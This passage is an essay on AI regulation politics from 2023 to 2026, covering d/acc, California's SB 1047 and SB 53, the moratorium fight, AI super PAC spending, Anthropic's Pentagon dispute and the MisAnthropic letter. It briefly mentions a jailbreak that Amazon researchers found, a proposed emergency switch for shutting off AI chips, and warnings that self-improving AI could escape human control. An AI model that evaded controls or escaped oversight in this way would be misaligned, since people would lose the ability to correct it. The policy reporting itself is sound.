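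Attack and defense are sometimes hard to separate. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* also objects that the plan relies on inventors sharing a certain culture, while incentives tend to shape culture over time. And almost any developer can say that it is building defenses. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calling defense against other AI the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. Pachocki added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, but a rival could use the same argument to justify going even faster.

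Buterin thinks the best objection is that there may not be time. If superhuman AI is five years away, the world may not have secure computers and clean air by then. For that case he suggests two stronger measures. One is liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give everyone a reason to improve their security, but it seems harsh on a small hospital that cannot keep out an attacker that defeats the richest companies.

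Buterin's other proposal is a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so governments could not quietly exempt their own armies. Consumer devices would be unaffected. Buterin regards this as a stopgap, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

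Ball opposes chip controls that would inspect what people compute, partly because they would build a security hole into the hardware. Buterin's version would not inspect anything, so it avoids the worst threat to privacy, but hackers could still try to block or forge the signatures. Any one of the three bodies could also shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which gives each of them much of the power that d/acc is supposed to prevent anyone from having.

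## What each side did about regulation from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, AI companies seemed willing to accept regulation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Congress that AI could go "quite wrong" and that his company wanted to work with the government to prevent it. By March 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were asking the Trump administration to block state AI laws, according to *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules*.

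In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. It gave officials no power to stop a release, but many investors hated it. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in 2024, and Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes them saying that they had discussed AI policy with him over dinner and "confirmed" it. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025, people who shared Andreessen's outlook had almost entirely displaced those who worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden.

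### California's SB 1047

The first big legislative fight was in California, where state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model contributed to a disaster such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage.

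The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, co-sponsored the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI would probably have had to comply. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener made many of them, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Andreessen's firm, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did prominent Democrats including Nancy Pelosi. Critics in venture capital said it would discourage developers from publishing open models, since nobody can control what strangers do with a published model. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Most free-market policy analysts also opposed the bill. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, thought the law should regulate people's conduct rather than the models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that states were about to stifle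 the industry, and the libertarian magazine Reason attacked the bill for its effects on open-source software.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. The veto was hardly libertarian, since his first objection was that the bill covered too little.

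SB 1047 was also milder than the licensing agency that libertarians usually warn about. Companies would have written their own safety plans, and an amendment in August removed a proposed state office to oversee them. Someone who objects mainly to regulators' ignorance should have found the amended bill easier to accept. Some critics softened, but the main industry opponents did not. They could reply that a court would still have to decide whether a safety plan was good enough, which requires much of the same knowledge a regulator would need.

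### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Thierer had proposed something similar a year earlier, a "learning period" in which lawmakers would hold off until they understood the technology better. Supporters of pausing AI make a similar argument about developers, who they think should wait because the consequences are uncertain.

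Large technology companies and venture capitalists supported the moratorium, arguing that fifty sets of state rules would be hard for startups to follow and would help China catch up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it in The New York Times as too blunt, since Congress had no national rules to replace the state ones. He wanted a federal law requiring developers to publish their safety policies.

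On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI catastrophe. Republican governors objected to losing their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated a five-year version, withdrew her support because she thought it failed to protect children and musicians. People who feared extinction also opposed the moratorium, but they were a small part of the opposition.

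### State laws and the push to override them

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law omits SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Ball, who had left Mercatus, had been one of the best-known critics of SB 1047, but he praised SB 53's drafters for their restraint and their grasp of the technology.

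New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, co-written by Assemblymember Alex Bores. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, the original bill would have been the most expansive state law on testing and reporting for advanced models, but the governor substantially "gutted" it. She signed a version close to California's law that December.

Trump's order, issued the same month, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. But a president can't repeal a state law, so the industry still needed Congress. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a single national framework that overrides state rules as the "one thing" the companies want. Lawyers use the term preemption when a national law overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject.

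Supporting federal preemption of state AI laws is awkward for libertarians and accelerationists because it looks like the central control both groups dislike. Libertarians usually want power spread out, partly because people can leave a badly governed state. E/acc's founders think societies learn through variety, and fifty states trying different rules would provide some of that variety.

The best reply is that one state can regulate the whole country. A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so voters in Texas may end up living under a California law they had no say in. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has warned about such patchworks for years. This is a good argument against laws that dictate how developers build a model, but it is weaker against SB 53, because a company can publish one safety plan for everybody.

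The 2025 moratorium would have put nothing in place of the state laws, which suits people who want less government overall. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would turn several of those laws into federal law, giving developers a single set of rules, though not necessarily a less strict one. Many safety-minded technophiles had long said that AI needed national or even international rules, yet in 2025 they defended the rights of states. Both camps seem to have cared more about how strict the rules would be than about which level of government wrote them.

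### Two networks of super PACs

In August 2025, supporters of preemption launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later and called for stronger safeguards.

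Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Amodei separately gave $1 million without that condition. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for policy work can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

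Neither network is a good measure of libertarian conviction. Andreessen believes in free markets, but his firm also invests in AI startups, and a single set of national rules would be convenient for OpenAI regardless of Brockman's views on government. Leading the Future runs separate arms for Democrats and Republicans and spent heavily on candidates who were going to win anyway, as businesses often do when they want allies in Congress. The other side also raised money from people who build AI, so the contest was partly between AI companies.

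Published totals for the election differ widely. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a count by the writer Molly White, but her own article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), gives a figure three times as large.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | The two networks' spending in primaries only | Sledge |
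| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs' spending for or against candidates, from federal records as of November 6 | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

White puts cryptocurrency's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, so the last two figures agree. The smaller gap between $72.3 million and $79 million is probably because the sources list different committees.

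Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from the venture capital and OpenAI side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules, so the skeptics' side was outspent, at least on candidates. The $44.4 million includes groups that Gage calls AI populists, who draw on teachers' unions and Democratic donors as well as technology workers. They mostly object to who controls AI and may not worry about extinction at all.

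These totals leave out some of the money. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, but its side's recorded spending on candidates was only $27.9 million. The rest may have gone to staff and general advertising, or some donors may not yet have paid what they promised.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Much of the money went to one Democratic primary in New York City, where Bores was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of Stan's figures.

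Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher. The loss may well have discouraged politicians who were considering writing AI safety laws. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not reject the policy, and outside groups spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. One primary can't show whether the advertisements hurt him or Lasher was just the more popular candidate.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers suggested that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

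### The November results

Leading the Future entered three competitive general election races and lost them all. It spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

The Democrats Public First backed did well, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. One of the winners, Scott Wiener, will take the San Francisco seat that Pelosi held when she opposed his bill. The populist groups had the best record, as all 11 candidates they targeted lost.

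Gage warns that these results are hard to interpret. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the populists' targets were Republicans. The split within Public First supports her warning. The same network with the same message mostly won with Democrats and lost with Republicans, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. The results do show that industry money could not save its candidates in a bad year for their party. They are much weaker evidence of what voters think of AI catastrophe, because candidates talked about data centers more than any other AI issue.

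### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over a military contract tested the skeptics' principles more directly than any election. Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in February 2026 that the company was a "supply-chain risk". That label, previously used for foreign adversaries, can stop military contractors from dealing with a company. The formal designation followed on March 5, and Anthropic sued four days later, according to Phillips in *When AI Ethics Collide with National Security*.

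Libertarian organizations sided with Anthropic. The Cato Institute joined several civil liberties groups in a brief arguing that the government was punishing Anthropic for protected speech. On this view, developers make editorial choices when they decide how a model should answer, much as a newspaper editor does. Huddleston also made a free-market argument. The Cato Institute quoted her as saying that the Pentagon told a private company to change its product "or face being largely blacklisted." Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Amicus Brief Blasting Illegal Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026) announced another brief supporting the company, from a foundation that campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government.

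Cato's position is consistent, and it could also help AI developers against other regulators. If a model's design is protected speech, a state might find it hard to order a developer to retrain a model for safety. Cato could therefore defend Anthropic against the Pentagon and later use the same argument against a law that Anthropic supports.

Investors who had warned about government control gave Anthropic much less help. In *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, Albergotti (2026) reported that Silicon Valley's biggest players, including Anthropic's backers, stayed silent. Andreessen joked on Twitter that everyone who had favored government control of AI now opposed it. Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes weapons for the military, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces.

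Wiblin (2026), who has called for more oversight of AI for years, answers both of them. He argues that supporting safety standards doesn't commit anyone to letting the government ruin a company that won't help with surveillance. Someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief demands bribes to reopen them. Wiblin accepts Luckey's point that officials may reasonably prefer suppliers who set no conditions, and says they could have ended the contract and hired someone else. But he thinks a democracy has to let people refuse work they object to.

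Wiblin seems right about the charge of hypocrisy, and some of the skeptics can be defended the same way. A person can oppose safety rules and still think that the military should choose its own suppliers. But a general fear of political control over AI is much harder to reconcile with indifference to the supply-chain label, which went well beyond choosing a supplier. Andreessen's joke doesn't show whether he approved of the label.

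The dispute also damaged what Read, in *What Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon tells us*, describes as a loose alliance between the Bay Area's rationalists and the accelerationist right, who shared a dislike of "wokeness" and a faith in AI's progress. Many rationalists were now furious with their former allies. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, argued that the government had shown it couldn't be trusted with the supply-chain power and should probably lose it. Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, yet he sounded more libertarian in this dispute than several accelerationists.

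Read thinks the accelerationists' motives were mainly financial. Musk's xAI wanted the Pentagon's business, and Claude threatened the business of companies such as Palantir that sell software to the military. This is plausible, but Read infers the pressure on Hegseth from who stood to gain. Self-interest also doesn't explain why OpenAI and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, supported it in court.

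Anthropic also asked a federal appeals court in Washington to pause the designation, but the court refused on April 8, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance.

### A safety shutdown under Trump

By the spring of 2026 accelerationists were losing influence in Washington. The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot* attributes the change partly to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed security officials, and partly to the departure of David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar. The administration drew up a plan for overseeing advanced models, which Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* describes as a worse version of Biden's.

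In June the government went further and placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone. The government imposed the controls because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only minor flaws that were already known, and a security expert who read the research thought it would help defenders more than attackers. The government lifted the controls within about three weeks (Addington, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*).

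Sacks defended the shutdown, saying Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. He had earlier complained that Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies", although that order could not take a model off the market. Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* concludes that such investors only ever cared about power. Sacks's two positions do contrast sharply, but for the other investors Techdirt relies largely on their silence, and people who depend on an administration's goodwill may keep quiet about things they dislike.

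The shutdown is fairly good evidence for the skeptics' warning that officials would use safety as a reason to seize control of AI, because officials took a leading product offline with little public explanation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes a related fear among critics of the new oversight plan, that the government might refuse to approve models it considers "woke". Safety-minded technophiles who want a licensing agency have to explain how they would prevent this. One answer is to write the grounds for a shutdown into law and have courts review each decision quickly, but that would not help much in an emergency.

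### Accelerationists against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organized an open letter against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it. It calls on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power".

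The signatories are an unlikely group. They include Guillaume Verdon, Nate Soares, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and Émile P. Torres, who helped coin the term TESCREAL to criticize the movements of both Verdon and Soares. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, signed, as did the founder of PauseAI. Tim Estes, who also signed, chairs Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that Gage counts among Leading the Future's allies. The list had more than 1,000 names by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

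Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that Verdon worries about Anthropic's growing power and expects it to use regulatory capture to restrict its competitors with safety rules. Verdon had also blamed Anthropic, without public evidence, for the brief fall of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. His stated reasons fit what he has said for years about central control, so his signature represents an alliance against one company, not a change of mind about AI or a new fear of extinction.

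The wording made this alliance possible. Verdon can take the accusation that Anthropic lobbies for "self-serving regulation" to mean that it wants rules that shut out competitors. But *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers themselves accuse Anthropic of lobbying to *weaken* AI safety bills. Verdon would probably campaign against a law that satisfied the organizers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, acknowledged that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

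Some people who shared the criticisms did not sign. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, agreed that Anthropic was seeking power but found the text too strong. Hendrycks said that many AI safety groups agreed in private but feared losing relationships or future funding. If he is right, these groups kept quiet for reasons similar to those that may have kept investors quiet about the Pentagon.
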